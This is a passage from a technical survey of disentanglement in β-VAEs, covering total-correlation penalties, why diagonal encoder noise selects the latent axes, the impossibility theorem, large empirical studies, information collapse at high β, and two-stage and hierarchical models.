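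Higgins and colleagues made two qualifications that later summaries often omit. They often saw latents line up with factors people find intuitive, but wrote that nothing guarantees this. They also found that disentanglement falls again when β is too high. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (Vu, Wan and Wei, 2026) attributes this fall to the code losing its information about the factors.

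Raising β changes several things at once, though, and the experiment cannot tell which of them separated the factors.

### Three parts of the rate

One can write the rate as a sum of three terms. Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset and q(zⱼ) the distribution of latent j alone. For any input and code,

ln [q(z|x) / p(z)] = ln [q(z|x) / q(z)] + ln [q(z) / ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)] + Σⱼ ln [q(zⱼ) / p(zⱼ)]

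The intermediate distributions cancel, provided that the prior treats the latents as independent. Averaging over inputs and codes turns each logarithm into an information measure:

R = I(X;Z) + TC + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

The mutual information I(X;Z) is the amount of information the code carries about the input. The total correlation, TC, measures how far the latents are from being independent of one another, and the last term measures how far each latent, taken alone, is from its prior. The rate is the sum of all three, so TC and the last term increase the rate without adding information about the input.

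For example, if two latents each follow the prior exactly but have a correlation of 0.8, the last term is zero and TC = −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 nats. A code that carries the same information in uncorrelated latents has a rate 0.51 nats lower.

A β-VAE multiplies all three terms by β. Chen and colleagues, who derived this version of the split, suspected that only the total correlation mattered, so their model, β-TCVAE, applies β to that term alone and leaves the other two at a weight of 1. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE uses an equivalent loss, D + R + γTC. They argued that penalizing mutual information more heavily is neither necessary nor desirable, because it removes the information needed to recover the factors.

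The two models differ mainly in how they estimate TC, which is hard because q(z) is a mixture with one component per training image. β-TCVAE uses a weighted estimate from each small batch of images. FactorVAE shuffles each latent separately across a batch, which destroys any dependence between latents. It then trains a second network to distinguish shuffled codes from real ones, and the better that network does, the larger the estimated TC. This estimate was consistently too low, but the true TC still fell during training.

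On dSprites, FactorVAE's best average score on the majority-vote measure was about 0.82 and β-VAE's was 0.73, both at a reconstruction error of about 45. On 3D Shapes, a set of rendered scenes, the two models' best averages were similar, and FactorVAE reconstructed slightly better. Neither model reliably encoded shape in a separate latent. Chen and colleagues found higher MIG for β-TCVAE than for β-VAE, particularly at large β, but about half of the β-TCVAE runs could still do poorly.

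These gains are not evidence for a rate limit, because both models give the penalty on I(X;Z) the same weight as an ordinary VAE. Chen and colleagues tested the rate more directly by removing that penalty completely while keeping the penalty on TC, and they saw no significant difference in performance. *Learning disentangled representations with the Wasserstein Autoencoder* (2020) cites this result as a sign that mutual information has little or no role in disentanglement, but notes that the effect of a high value is still under discussion. The result comes from one ablation on simple data, but the original β-VAE experiment included no test of this kind.

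On the chair images, β-TCVAE also captured two properties that β-VAE had missed: chair material and leg rotation on swivel chairs. Chen and colleagues think such subtle properties need more information in the code, which a larger β on the whole rate would have removed. The evidence comes from traversals, so it is suggestive at best.

A low TC does not guarantee disentanglement either. Kim and Mnih point out that TC is zero when a code has fully collapsed or when only one latent is still active.

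Others have split the total correlation further. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (Esmaeili, Wu and colleagues, 2018) puts separate penalty weights on dependence between groups of latents and dependence within a group, which helped separate discrete factors from continuous ones. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) writes the total correlation as the mutual information within pairs of latents plus the dependence between the pairs. All of these terms are zero when the latents are independent, even if each latent mixes several factors.

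### How the encoder's noise fixes the axes

Suppose an image depends on colour and size, which are independent standard Gaussian variables. One code stores colour in the first latent and size in the second. Another stores (colour + size)/√2 and (colour − size)/√2, which turns the axes by 45°. The latents of the second code are also independent standard Gaussians and hold the same information, but each one mixes colour and size.

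Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, proved that the standard VAE loss is the same for a code and a rotated copy of it if the encoder can output any Gaussian. If the encoder rotates all the codes by some angle and the decoder reverses the rotation before decoding, the reconstructions don't change, so D doesn't change. The prior is rotationally symmetric, so R doesn't change either. This holds for every β.

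In practice the encoder outputs only one mean and one standard deviation per latent, so its noise has a diagonal covariance matrix, with no correlation between latents. Designers chose this form because it takes little computation. If one latent has little noise and another has a lot, rotating the code by 45° makes their noise correlated, and a diagonal encoder cannot produce correlated noise. It must use a different noise distribution, which gives a higher loss. Burgess and colleagues had guessed that the encoder's noise caused the factors to separate, and Rolínek and colleagues explained why.

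Their example has a linear decoder that maps two latents, a and b, to three pixels with values 4a + b, −3a + b and 5a − b. The decoder multiplies noise in a by 4, −3 and 5, so that noise adds 16 + 9 + 25 = 50 times its variance to the squared error. Noise in b adds only 3 times its variance. When the working latents have little noise, the rate depends on the noise almost entirely through −½ ln(s_a² · s_b²), where s_a² and s_b² are the two noise variances. A fixed rate therefore fixes their product, and the encoder can change only how precision is divided between a and b. The table sets the product to 0.0001.

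| | Original axes | Axes turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Error per unit of noise, first latent | 50 | 30.5 |
| Error per unit of noise, second latent | 3 | 22.5 |
| Best noise variances | 0.0024 and 0.041 | 0.0086 and 0.012 |
| Total squared error from noise | 0.245 | 0.524 |

The rotated code has more than twice the error at the same rate. Reducing its error to 0.245 would take another 0.76 nats, or 1.1 bits. On the original axes, one latent matters a lot and the other very little, so the encoder can encode the first precisely and the second coarsely. After the rotation, both latents matter about equally, so both need precision.

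Each latent's effect on the pixels is a vector, here (4, −3, 5) for a and (1, 1, −1) for b, and the lowest possible error is proportional to the product of the vectors' lengths. Rotating the latent axes changes these lengths but not the area of the parallelogram that the vectors span. For a given area, the product of the lengths is smallest when the vectors are perpendicular, so a diagonal encoder favours latents whose effects are perpendicular in pixel space. In a linear model, these are the principal components. If two perpendicular effects have the same length, however, every rotation of that pair gives the same error, so none is favoured.

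For a nonlinear decoder, Rolínek and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the best linear approximation at each data point. Their proof covers a simplified problem in which every latent is either active with little noise or collapsed. In their experiments, this simplification matched the actual rate to within 3% for over 90% of training. The result holds for any β. A larger β may help collapse the surplus latents, and so bring the model into the regime where the argument applies, but it does not determine the axes.

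They tested this by training a β-VAE whose encoder could output correlated noise. This model is still penalized for rate but no longer has the restriction that fixes the axes. The scores below use an adapted version of MIG. One synthetic dataset maps a square of two factors linearly into three dimensions, and the other maps it nonlinearly into six.

| | β-VAE, diagonal noise | β-VAE, correlated noise allowed | Plain autoencoder |
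|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Linear synthetic data | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Nonlinear synthetic data | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

With correlated noise allowed, the β-VAE scored about the same as an autoencoder with no rate penalty, or worse. Scores varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.31, but the direction was the same on all three datasets. Of the work on single-layer codes, this comparison most cleanly separates the effect of rate from that of architecture, and most of the effect comes from the architecture. An ordinary VAE with diagonal noise scored 0.21 on dSprites, so a larger β did appear to help once the noise was restricted to be diagonal.

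Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, reached the same conclusion about perpendicular effects by a different argument. They showed that as the decoder variance σ² of a nonlinear VAE approaches zero, the ELBO approaches the log-likelihood minus a penalty on effects that are not perpendicular. On synthetic and image data, their VAEs recovered the true factors when the process that generated the data also had perpendicular effects. The threshold βσ² is close to zero in this limit, so the bottleneck discards almost nothing, yet the pull towards particular axes remains.

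### Small changes to the images

Whether the latents' effects are perpendicular, and how large each one is, depends on how the pixels change, so none of this explains why the axes should match factors that people can name. On dSprites and similar datasets, the effects happen to coincide with changes in position, size and other factors that the datasets' designers varied one by one.

Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for (Beta-)VAE Based Architectures*, tested whether the success of VAEs depends on this coincidence. They altered standard datasets by applying a mild transformation to each image. The transformation leaves the factors behind each image unchanged, so a perfect code is as possible for the altered data as for the original. But the directions in which the images vary most no longer line up with single factors.

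After Zietlow and colleagues altered the images, the leading VAE-based methods failed to produce disentangled codes. A method without a VAE's noisy encoder did as well as before, so it is unlikely that the images had simply become too hard. The test shows that a β-VAE separates colour from size on the standard benchmarks because of how those two factors change the pixels. It does not show how often natural data would cause the same failure, because Zietlow and colleagues designed the changes using knowledge of what determines a VAE's axes.

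### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can avoid this kind of dependence on the data. If the true factors z are two or more independent continuous variables, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every component of f(z) changes with every component of z.

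The proof takes the 45° turn from the colour and size example and extends it to other distributions:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which gives independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the resulting cloud of points with a matrix that has no zero entries. A standard Gaussian cloud looks the same after any rotation, so the new coordinates are again independent standard Gaussians, but each now mixes all the old ones.
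4. Undo the second step and then the first, which restores the original distributions.

Two different worlds could produce the same images with the same frequencies. In one, the generative process samples colour and size and renders an image. In the other, it samples the mixed variables, converts them back to colour and size, and renders the image in the same way. A code that is disentangled for one world is entangled for the other, and someone who sees only the images cannot tell which world produced them, however many they see.

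Applying f to a noisy code and having the decoder undo it leaves the code's mutual information with the image unchanged. If the code has the same distribution as the factors, its total correlation also stays at zero. A rate limit therefore cannot distinguish a code whose latents match single named factors from its transformed version, and neither can a requirement that the latents be independent.

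The theorem is about learning from arbitrary data with no assumptions. It shows that every method fails for some way of generating the same images, but not that it fails on the images people care about. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that leads certain models to the true factors. Diagonal noise is an assumption of this kind about the model, since it penalizes some rotations more than others. The matching assumption about the data is that the factors have perpendicular effects, as they do in dSprites. Locatello and colleagues argue that disentanglement requires both kinds of assumption and that researchers should state which ones they rely on.

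### A study of over 12,000 models

To see how well the usual assumptions work, Locatello and colleagues trained six methods on seven datasets, with six settings of the regularisation strength and 50 random seeds for each setting. The methods were β-VAE (with β from 1 to 16), the capacity schedule, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE, which pushes the correlations between latents towards zero. The datasets were dSprites, three variants of it with random colours, noise or patches of a painting, and one image set each of cars, toys and simple 3D scenes. Every model had ten latents and the same convolutional architecture.

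The strength of regularisation had no consistent effect on disentanglement. The best β depended on the dataset and the score used, and no method was best in every case. In a rough breakdown by regression, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores on average, and method and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% was due to the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

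By that count, regularization strength added 22 percentage points, about half as much as luck. Even this figure overstates the effect of rate, because strength weights a penalty on information in only two of the six methods, β-VAE and the capacity schedule. In the other four, it weights a penalty on dependence between latents.

Someone with unlabelled data would also need a way to recognise a good run. Locatello and colleagues found no clear relationship between the disentanglement scores and the reconstruction error, rate, ELBO or estimated total correlation. They then tested whether settings chosen with labels from one dataset transferred to another. The best settings from one dataset matched or beat a randomly chosen model on a different dataset in 59.3% of trials under the same score, and in 54.9% when the score changed too. When only the seed changed, the figure was 80.7%, so tuning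 works mostly for people who already have labels for their data.

As regularisation increased, the total correlation of noisy samples from the encoder generally fell, as intended. But in β-VAE and β-TCVAE the total correlation of the encoder's means rose, and the means are what people usually score and use. For example, suppose that two latents always have the same mean, that this mean has variance 0.1 over the dataset, and that each latent adds its own noise with variance 0.9. The samples then have a correlation of only 0.1 and a total correlation of 0.005 nats, so a penalty on samples would barely penalise the duplication. Low-rate latents have this kind of noise, so a tighter rate limit can make a code look more independent just by making it noisier.

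The study also tested whether classifiers need fewer labelled examples to learn from disentangled codes, a common reason for wanting them. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with more efficient learning, but Locatello and colleagues advise caution because few of their models were well disentangled. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* adds that different scores do not always agree about which models are disentangled.

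The study is limited by its images, which were mostly synthetic, with a few discrete factors that varied independently. It also used the same architecture, number of latents and reconstruction loss throughout. The architecture and the loss are central to the argument about diagonal noise, but we can't tell from this study how much they matter. It is still a fair test of the claim about β, and a larger β did not reliably produce disentangled latents.

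### Discrete values in place of a price on rate

If disentanglement has to come from assumptions, one response is to build in stronger ones. In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) restrict each latent to its own small set of learned values and apply unusually strong weight decay.

Restricting each latent to a few learned values also limits the rate, though in a different way from β. Ten latents with eight values each can hold at most 30 bits. A list of 2³⁰ unrelated codes would have the same limit, but the ten latents build their roughly one billion codes from only 80 learned numbers, so each number appears in many codes. A decoder with small weights cannot easily memorise a different effect for every combination, so it does better when each value of a latent has much the same effect everywhere. The codes also can't be rotated freely, because turning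 the grid of allowed codes by 45° moves most of its points off the grid.

Hsu and colleagues found that autoencoders with quantised latents consistently beat earlier methods on standard benchmarks, without worse reconstruction. Each latent was more likely to encode only one factor, and simple predictors could recover the factors more easily. This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to get named factors from unlabelled data. It supports combining a particular arrangement of the bits with a simple decoder, but provides little evidence about the number of bits.

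The theorem's reasoning still loosely applies, because many other assignments of codes to images would use the same number of bits. The method works when the assignment that is simplest for the decoder also matches the factors people would name.

### Factors that vary together

The penalties on dependence are all based on the assumption that the true factors are independent. In real data they often aren't. Larger animals tend to be heavier, and photographs of beaches tend to be bright. If two Gaussian factors have a correlation of 0.8, a code with one latent for each has a total correlation (TC) of up to 0.51 nats, approaching this limit when the latents carry little noise. A code that mixes the factors into two uncorrelated latents avoids this penalty. In this case, a heavier penalty on TC, or on the whole rate, disfavors the disentangled code.

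Chen and colleagues tried a mild version of this with computer-generated faces that varied only in pose. They made some poses up to four times as common as others, in some cases making the two angles depend on each other. β-TCVAE could still separate the angles, and did so more often than β-VAE, but it succeeded less often overall than with evenly sampled poses.

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, ran a much larger test. They introduced correlations between pairs of factors into standard datasets and trained 4,260 models with the main methods. The correlations carried over to the latents, so a latent that should have encoded one factor also responded to the other. This matters for fairness because a code for one attribute of a person can then carry information about another. They could undo the mixing by adding information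 that the unlabelled images lack, either through a small number of labels after training or through weak supervision during training, such as pairs of images known to share some factors.

Recent work has largely stopped asking a single penalty to do everything. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, combine the target rate of the capacity schedule with FactorVAE's penalty:

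L = D + β|R − C| + γTC

They say the first penalty controls how much information passes through the bottleneck, and the second affects how that information is arranged. On seven image and tabular datasets, they report a better overall balance between disentanglement and reconstruction than five other VAEs achieved. This is less surprising given the loss's extra settings, since β-VAE and FactorVAE are both special cases of it.

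Lang and colleagues found that the low target rates common for images could discard real signal in tabular data. Neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, so a tight bottleneck can discard a lot of an image without losing its main factors, but the columns of a table usually overlap less. They also recommend training each model several times and matching latents across runs before interpreting any of them, because a latent that encodes one property in the first run may have a different position, or no counterpart, in the next.

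## The trade-off between disentanglement and reconstruction

A β-VAE with a large β usually produces blurry reconstructions. Its decoder receives a noisy code, and when distortion is measured by squared error, its best output is the average of all the images that could have produced that code. Suppose an image contains a white bar 10 pixels wide, and the code narrows the bar's position to seven neighbouring places. The average of those seven images is fully white across only four pixels, with a six-pixel grey ramp on either side. A larger β makes the code noisier, so more images share each code and the ramps get longer.

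As β increases, disentanglement scores such as MIG often rise to a peak and then fall. Past that peak, both reconstruction and disentanglement get worse, contrary to the usual view that this loss of detail improves disentanglement.

### How a score can fall while the latents stay separate

Vu and colleagues attribute the fall to the scores themselves. Besides MIG, they analyse Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP), which is computed from the squared correlations between latents and factors. For each factor, SAP takes the difference between the two highest squared correlations, then averages these differences over the factors.

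In the X-ray example, let the true factors be exposure, patient size and the shadow, with variances of 4, 1 and 0.25 respectively, and let the decoder variance σ² be 0.1. An optimal linear VAE gives each factor its own latent. The squared correlation between an active latent and its factor is 1 − βσ²/v, where v is the factor's variance. Each factor has zero correlation with the other latents.

| β | Exposure | Patient size | Shadow | SAP |
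|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SAP falls to zero even though no latent mixes two factors at any β. MIG has the same weakness, because the mutual information between Gaussian variables with squared correlation S is −½ ln(1 − S) nats, which falls to zero as S does. A low score on either metric can therefore mean that the latents mix the factors or that they no longer contain them.

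The score doesn't rise at first in this example because a linear VAE's latents line up with the principal components from the start. Nonlinear models have room to improve. At a low β they can store one factor in several latents, as Burgess and colleagues' VAE did with the moving dot. Duplicates narrow the gap between the best latent and the second best, so shutting down spare latents raises the score. Raising β further then removes necessary information from the remaining latents. This account of the peak is plausible, but Vu and colleagues' theory covers only the fall.

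The peak does not always appear. Srivastava, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Reconstruction of Disentangled Representation Learners via Multi-Stage Modelling*, trained β-TCVAEs with β from 1 to 10. MIG rose with β on Cars3D, a set of car images, and fell with β on SmallNORB, a set of toy images. β-TCVAE applies β only to the total correlation, so MIG can fall even without a heavier penalty on the information that the latents carry about the image.

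### A theorem about empty codes

Vu and colleagues prove that information vanishes in a linear Gaussian model. The input x is a matrix times the true factors, plus noise. The encoder computes z = Bx plus noise, where the matrix B is the encoder gain. The decoder outputs Az plus noise. Training can choose any covariance matrices for the encoder's and decoder's noise.

At a stationary point, where all derivatives of the loss are zero, the four quantities (A, B and the two noise covariances) must satisfy four equations. Vu and colleagues apply these equations repeatedly as an update rule. Writing W for the covariance of the encoder's noise, the gain after n rounds is

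Bₙ = β⁻ⁿ Wₙ W₀⁻¹ B₀

The encoder's noise never exceeds the prior's, so Wₙ stays bounded. For β > 1, the factor β⁻ⁿ therefore shrinks the gain to zero. At β = 2, ten rounds multiply the gain by less than 0.001. Once B is zero, the encoder outputs the prior for every input. The code then has no mutual information with any factor, and both MIG and SAP are zero.

The update leaves a stationary point unchanged, so B must equal B/β there. For β > 1, this requires B = 0.

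The theorem puts the collapse at β = 1 for every dataset, however much the data vary, whereas under the fixed-noise rule exposure stays in the X-ray code until β reaches 40. The results differ because the theorem lets the decoder learn its noise. If the data are Gaussian and the decoder can learn any noise covariance, it can reproduce the data distribution exactly without the code by matching its noise covariance to that of the data. Each nat in the code lowers the distortion by at most one nat and adds β nats to the penalty, as in the idealised loss H + (β − 1)I from the start of the discussion.

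Many VAEs lie between these cases and learn a single variance σ² for all outputs. For the X-rays with three latents, one can work out the β at which each factor leaves the code:

| Decoder noise | Shadow | Patient size | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at σ² = 0.1 | 2.5 | 10 | 40 |
| One learned variance | 1 | 1.33 | 2.29 |
| Any learned covariance | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A single learned variance cannot match three different variances, so using the code still lowers the loss at some values of β above 1. But a larger β raises the reconstruction error, and the learned σ² grows to match it, which raises the threshold βσ² further. The code therefore collapses at a much smaller β than with fixed noise.

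Most image β-VAEs are closer to the top row. Their decoders treat pixels as independent given the code, so without a code they cannot represent correlations between neighbouring pixels. In these models, latent directions collapse one at a time.

Autoregressive decoders, like the one on MNIST whose latent code stopped carrying information just above β = 1, are closer to the bottom row. The survey *Image Generation Models* (2026) presents the β-VAE as a remedy for such collapse, but this can only be right for β below 1.

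The theorem also cannot explain why latents would match factors. Its encoder can produce correlated noise, and Rolínek and colleagues showed that a VAE with such an encoder has no preferred axes. The linear model still describes how much information the code holds.

### From the linear model to images

Vu and colleagues first checked the theorem on simulated data with 100 observed dimensions, 5 factors and 10 latents. They ran 50 trials per setting, using both the update rule and an ordinary gradient-based optimiser. With both, SAP dropped to about zero once β exceeded 1.

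They then trained convolutional VAEs with 15 latents on dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D-Real, with eight values of β from 1 to 256 and 10 random seeds. The decoders output a separate probability that each pixel is bright, so they cannot replace the code with correlated noise. SAP and MIG peaked at intermediate values of β and fell at large ones, but more gradually than in the linear model, as one would expect from such decoders. The decline was most pronounced on MPI3D-Real, which consists of photographs.

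The experiments support the general claim that very large β removes the information the scores measure, but they do not support the theorem's threshold of β = 1. The best scores occurred above β = 1, which would be impossible if the threshold applied to these models.

### An added reconstruction penalty

As a remedy, Vu and colleagues propose the λβ-VAE, which adds a second reconstruction term:

L = D + βR + λ · (squared reconstruction error)

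Here λ is a weight the designer chooses, not the variance of a direction as in the earlier formulas. β is meant to control how the latents separate, while λ is meant to protect the information in them.

If the decoder has a fixed variance σ², β and λ act as a single weight. D is the squared error divided by 2σ², so the added term only multiplies D by 1 + 2λσ². Dividing the whole loss by this factor gives an ordinary β-VAE with the smaller weight β/(1 + 2λσ²). For example, when σ² = 0.1, setting β = 40 and λ = 45 gives the same model as β = 4 without the added term.

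In the theorem's setting, where the decoder learns its noise covariance, the penalty does something new. It counts errors in the decoder's mean output, which the decoder cannot hide by enlarging its noise. Solving the loss for one direction shows that the code now keeps the direction if its variance exceeds

(β − 1) / 2λ

and reduces the squared error to that same value. At β = 4, the X-ray code would keep only exposure with λ = 1, add patient size with λ = 4, and include the shadow with λ = 10. The penalty thus restores a threshold on variance in place of total collapse. Which factors survive still depends on how much they change the input, and a faint shadow is still the first to go.

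On the image datasets, Vu and colleagues trained each model for 150,000 steps without the penalty and then for another 50,000 steps with λ between 0 and 32. At large β, a positive λ improved reconstruction, and MIG and SAP deteriorated less. This helps anyone who has fixed β at a high value, but it is less clear whether λ does anything a lower β would not, because the comparison holds β constant and lets the rate change. The negative log-likelihood of the pixels and the squared error both grow as reconstructions get worse, so adding one to the other should act much like reducing β.

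The order of training may also matter. A tight bottleneck followed by a looser one resembles the capacity schedule of Burgess and colleagues, and it may let the model learn a few separate factors before it adds detail. Lowering β during the last 50,000 steps instead of adding λ would test this, but the design lacks that control.

Vu and colleagues choose β and λ by combining the reconstruction loss with 1 − MIG, after scaling both to lie between 0 and 1. The user decides how much weight each gets. This makes the choice explicit, but MIG requires the true factors, so the procedure can't be used on most unlabelled data. They also acknowledge that preserving information does not solve the identifiability problem, because a code that keeps all the information can still mix the factors.

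### Whether the conflict is unavoidable

Disentanglement does not itself require poor reconstruction. The dSprites dataset contains 737,280 images, one for each combination of shape, size, rotation and position, so listing the true factor values of an image takes 19.5 bits, or 13.5 nats. A decoder that received this list could reproduce the image without error, and each entry would correspond to one factor.

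A β-VAE misses that code because it penalises the information the code requires. At β = 4, a rate of 13.5 nats adds 54 nats to the loss, and training removes any part of the code that lowers the distortion by less than 4 nats for each nat of rate. The fine details of shape and rotation are among the first to be removed. In an ablation, Chen and colleagues found that dropping the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference, which is consistent with this explanation.

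Natural images also contain detail that named factors leave out. A person's age, hair colour and pose, for example, do not determine the individual hairs, the folds of the clothing or the background in a photograph. A code that contains only named factors must lose this detail. Adding latents to store it may let the decoder reconstruct the whole image from those latents and ignore the named factors, which researchers call the shortcut problem. The question is then whether a model can store the detail without disturbing the factors it has already separated.

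### Adding the detail in a second stage

*Overcoming the Disentanglement vs Reconstruction Trade-off via Jacobian Supervision* (Lezama, 2019) starts with a model that has a small disentangled code and then enlarges the code. As the code grows, training holds the Jacobian fixed for the original latents. The Jacobian records how much each pixel changes when a latent changes slightly. A latent that rotated the object in the small model must therefore rotate it the same way in the large one, and the new latents can only add what was missing.

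Srivastava and colleagues object that the second model has to learn the disentangled latents again, and that nothing guarantees that the new latents leave the old factors alone. Their own method, MS-VAE, freezes the first stage:

1. A β-TCVAE with ten latents learns the disentangled code and produces a blurry reconstruction.
2. A second encoder looks at the difference between the original and the blurry image and produces a detail code of 5 latents for Cars3D or 10 for SmallNORB.
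3. A second decoder receives the blurry image as its input. The detail code can only rescale and shift the activations inside this decoder, which makes it hard for the detail code to replace the image.

On SmallNORB, MS-VAE's reconstructions had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 59, where lower means more realistic. A β-TCVAE with the same number of parameters scored 146, so model size does not explain the improvement. MS-VAE scored better than Lezama's method on both datasets, and at low β it also beat an ordinary VAE of equal size.

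This score measures whether the detail is realistic, but not whether it is correct. The second stage never changes the disentangled code, so MIG stays the same as in the first stage. It is more informative to test whether the final image still depends on that code. Srivastava and colleagues fed the final reconstructions back into the first encoder and measured how much information the resulting codes shared with the codes of the original images. Replacing the detail code with random numbers lowered this information only moderately, while replacing the blurry image with noise removed most of it. The named factors therefore still controlled the output.

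They also trained classifiers to predict five properties of the toys from the disentangled code, the detail code, or both. Using both codes always gave the best accuracy. As β increased, accuracy from the disentangled code fell while accuracy from the detail code rose. The first stage had therefore lost some information about the labelled properties as well as texture, and the second stage stored that information in the detail code, which nobody had tried to disentangle.

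Two-stage methods therefore relieve the conflict between a sharp image and separate controls by giving the model more capacity, but the first stage's β still determines which properties end up in the interpretable part of the code. Making the first-stage code too small worsens this division of properties. When the first stage had only two latents, MS-VAE's disentangled code mixed several factors, and its detail code controlled obvious properties such as colour.

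### Separate controls for amount and arrangement

Lang and colleagues designed bfVAE to avoid the conflict within a single stage by penalizing total correlation and deviation from the target rate C separately. Their cleanest test uses simulated tables generated from known factors. The larger table has 100 columns that depend on six factors. The score below is Kim and Mnih's majority-vote measure, and the last column counts the latents that carry information.

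| Model | Reconstruction error | Disentanglement score | Working latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, β = 1 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 6 |
| FactorVAE | 1.28 | 1.00 | 6 |
| β-VAE, β = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 9 |
| bfVAE, C = 20 nats | 0.39 | 1.00 | 6 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.05 shows the familiar trade-off, as reconstruction improves but the code spreads six factors over nine latents. The bfVAE has the lowest error and a perfect disentanglement score, so on these data the trade-off came from the β-VAE's loss, not from the task. It is less clear that the target rate was essential. The bfVAE's loss penalized each nat of deviation from the target by 0.3, while FactorVAE's penalized every nat of rate by 1, and a FactorVAE with a smaller weight on the rate might have done as well.

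The real datasets have no known factors, so Lang and colleagues devised an index that measures the extent to which different latents affect different features. The index agreed well with the established scores on the simulated tables. It is harder to interpret for images, because lighting and pose affect many of the same pixels, and a code with one latent for each would score lower because of the overlap.

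bfVAE ranked first on both image datasets by this index. On CelebA, with a target of 125 nats, it had 14 working latents and a reconstruction error of 11.1, compared with 10.2 for an ordinary VAE. A β-VAE with β = 150 had an error of 19.6 and only one working latent, which makes it a weak competitor. On MNIST, bfVAE had the lowest error of the six models, but not every latent stood for a single property. One turned a slanted 1 into a 3 and also changed the slant.

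bfVAE did not have the advantage on every dataset. On a table of statistics from the 2018 football World Cup, a β-VAE with β = 0.03 reconstructed the data slightly better than bfVAE and also separated the features better according to one of the two versions of the index.

### Why tables collapse sooner

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, compared five kinds of VAE on four tabular datasets and dSprites, with three seeds each. All models had ten latents, and the β-VAE used β = 4 throughout. To test whether the latents still affected the output, they moved each one across its usual range and measured the average change. The last column gives this change as a share of the change in an ordinary VAE.

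| Data | Features | Error, VAE | Error, β-VAE | Effect of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | about 100 | 0.477 | 0.951 | 0.4% |
| Credit Default | 23 | 0.246 | 0.523 | 54% |
| Bank Marketing | about 50 | 0.297 | 0.791 | 22% |
| Wine Quality | 11 | 0.361 | 0.867 | 32% |
| dSprites | 4,096 | 0.246 | 0.260 | 79% |

On Adult Income, the code carried almost no information, even at a β that would be mild in many image studies. Roy and colleagues, like Lang and colleagues, attribute this to tables being less redundant than images, since age, education and occupation each add information that the others don't.

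Suppose the loss sums squared errors over table columns scaled to variance 1, with σ² = 1. The table's principal components then have an average variance of 1, but under the linear rule at β = 4, a component stays in the code only if its variance exceeds 4, the total variance of four columns. In an image, a single factor changes many pixels at once, and its variance adds up across them.

On this view, part of the difference between tables and images is a matter of units. Consistent with this, Lang and colleagues chose β values between 0.03 and 0.3 for their β-VAEs on tables with up to 100 columns, 20 on MNIST and 150 on CelebA. But the number of features doesn't fully explain these choices, because they used β = 3 for a table of gene activity with 20,264 columns, more than the number of pixel values in a CelebA image.

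In the dSprites row, all five models have errors of about 0.25. The pixels are 0 or 1, so a decoder that output 0.5 everywhere would have the same squared error per pixel, and an entirely black image would do better because the shapes cover only a small part of the picture. Unless the errors are on some other scale, none of these models reconstructed dSprites well, and we can't conclude much from the small gap between VAE and β-VAE. The effect of the latents is better evidence that the image code survived.

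Roy and colleagues tested only one β, so we can't tell whether the tables would have kept a useful code at β = 1.5 or 2. In their results, FactorVAE, which penalises dependence but keeps the ordinary VAE's penalty on information, had errors within about 16% of the ordinary VAE's on every table, while the β-VAE's errors were about two to nearly three times as high. β-TCVAE, with a weight of 6 on total correlation, fell in between. Its penalty targets the same quantity as FactorVAE's, so how a model estimates dependence, and how heavily it weights the estimate, can also affect reconstruction error.

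None of the penalties clearly improved disentanglement on the tabular data. Average MIG was highest for the ordinary VAE, at 0.146, and fell to 0.051 for the β-VAE, whereas on dSprites the β-VAE raised it from 0.052 to 0.099. The differences in MIG between models were not statistically significant, and MIG is less informative for tabular data because the true factors are unknown. MIG also did not correlate significantly with how well a classifier could use the code.

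## Whether stacked latent layers learn levels of abstraction

All the codes so far have had a single layer of latents. A hierarchical VAE stacks several. The top layer, z_L, might encode that a picture shows a chair, the middle layers might encode the type of legs and the colour, and the bottom layer, z_1, might encode the grain of the wood. Nobody specifies which layer should encode what, so any such division has to come from the loss, the architecture or the data.

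### A prior built in steps

In place of one fixed Gaussian, a hierarchical VAE has a prior with a factor for each layer:

p(z) = p(z_L) · p(z_{L−1} | z_L) · … · p(z_1 | z_2, …, z_L)

The top layer has a standard Gaussian prior. For every other layer, a network takes the layers above as input and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent. The model generates an image by sampling the layers from the top down and then decoding them. In the simplest version, the Markov hierarchical VAE, each layer depends only on the one directly above it, and the decoder receives only the bottom layer, z_1.

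The rate becomes a sum with one term per layer. Each term, the layer-wise rate, measures how far the encoder's distribution for that layer is from the distribution predicted from the layers above. A layer can therefore contain a lot of information about the image and still have a rate of zero, if the layers above already determine all of that information.

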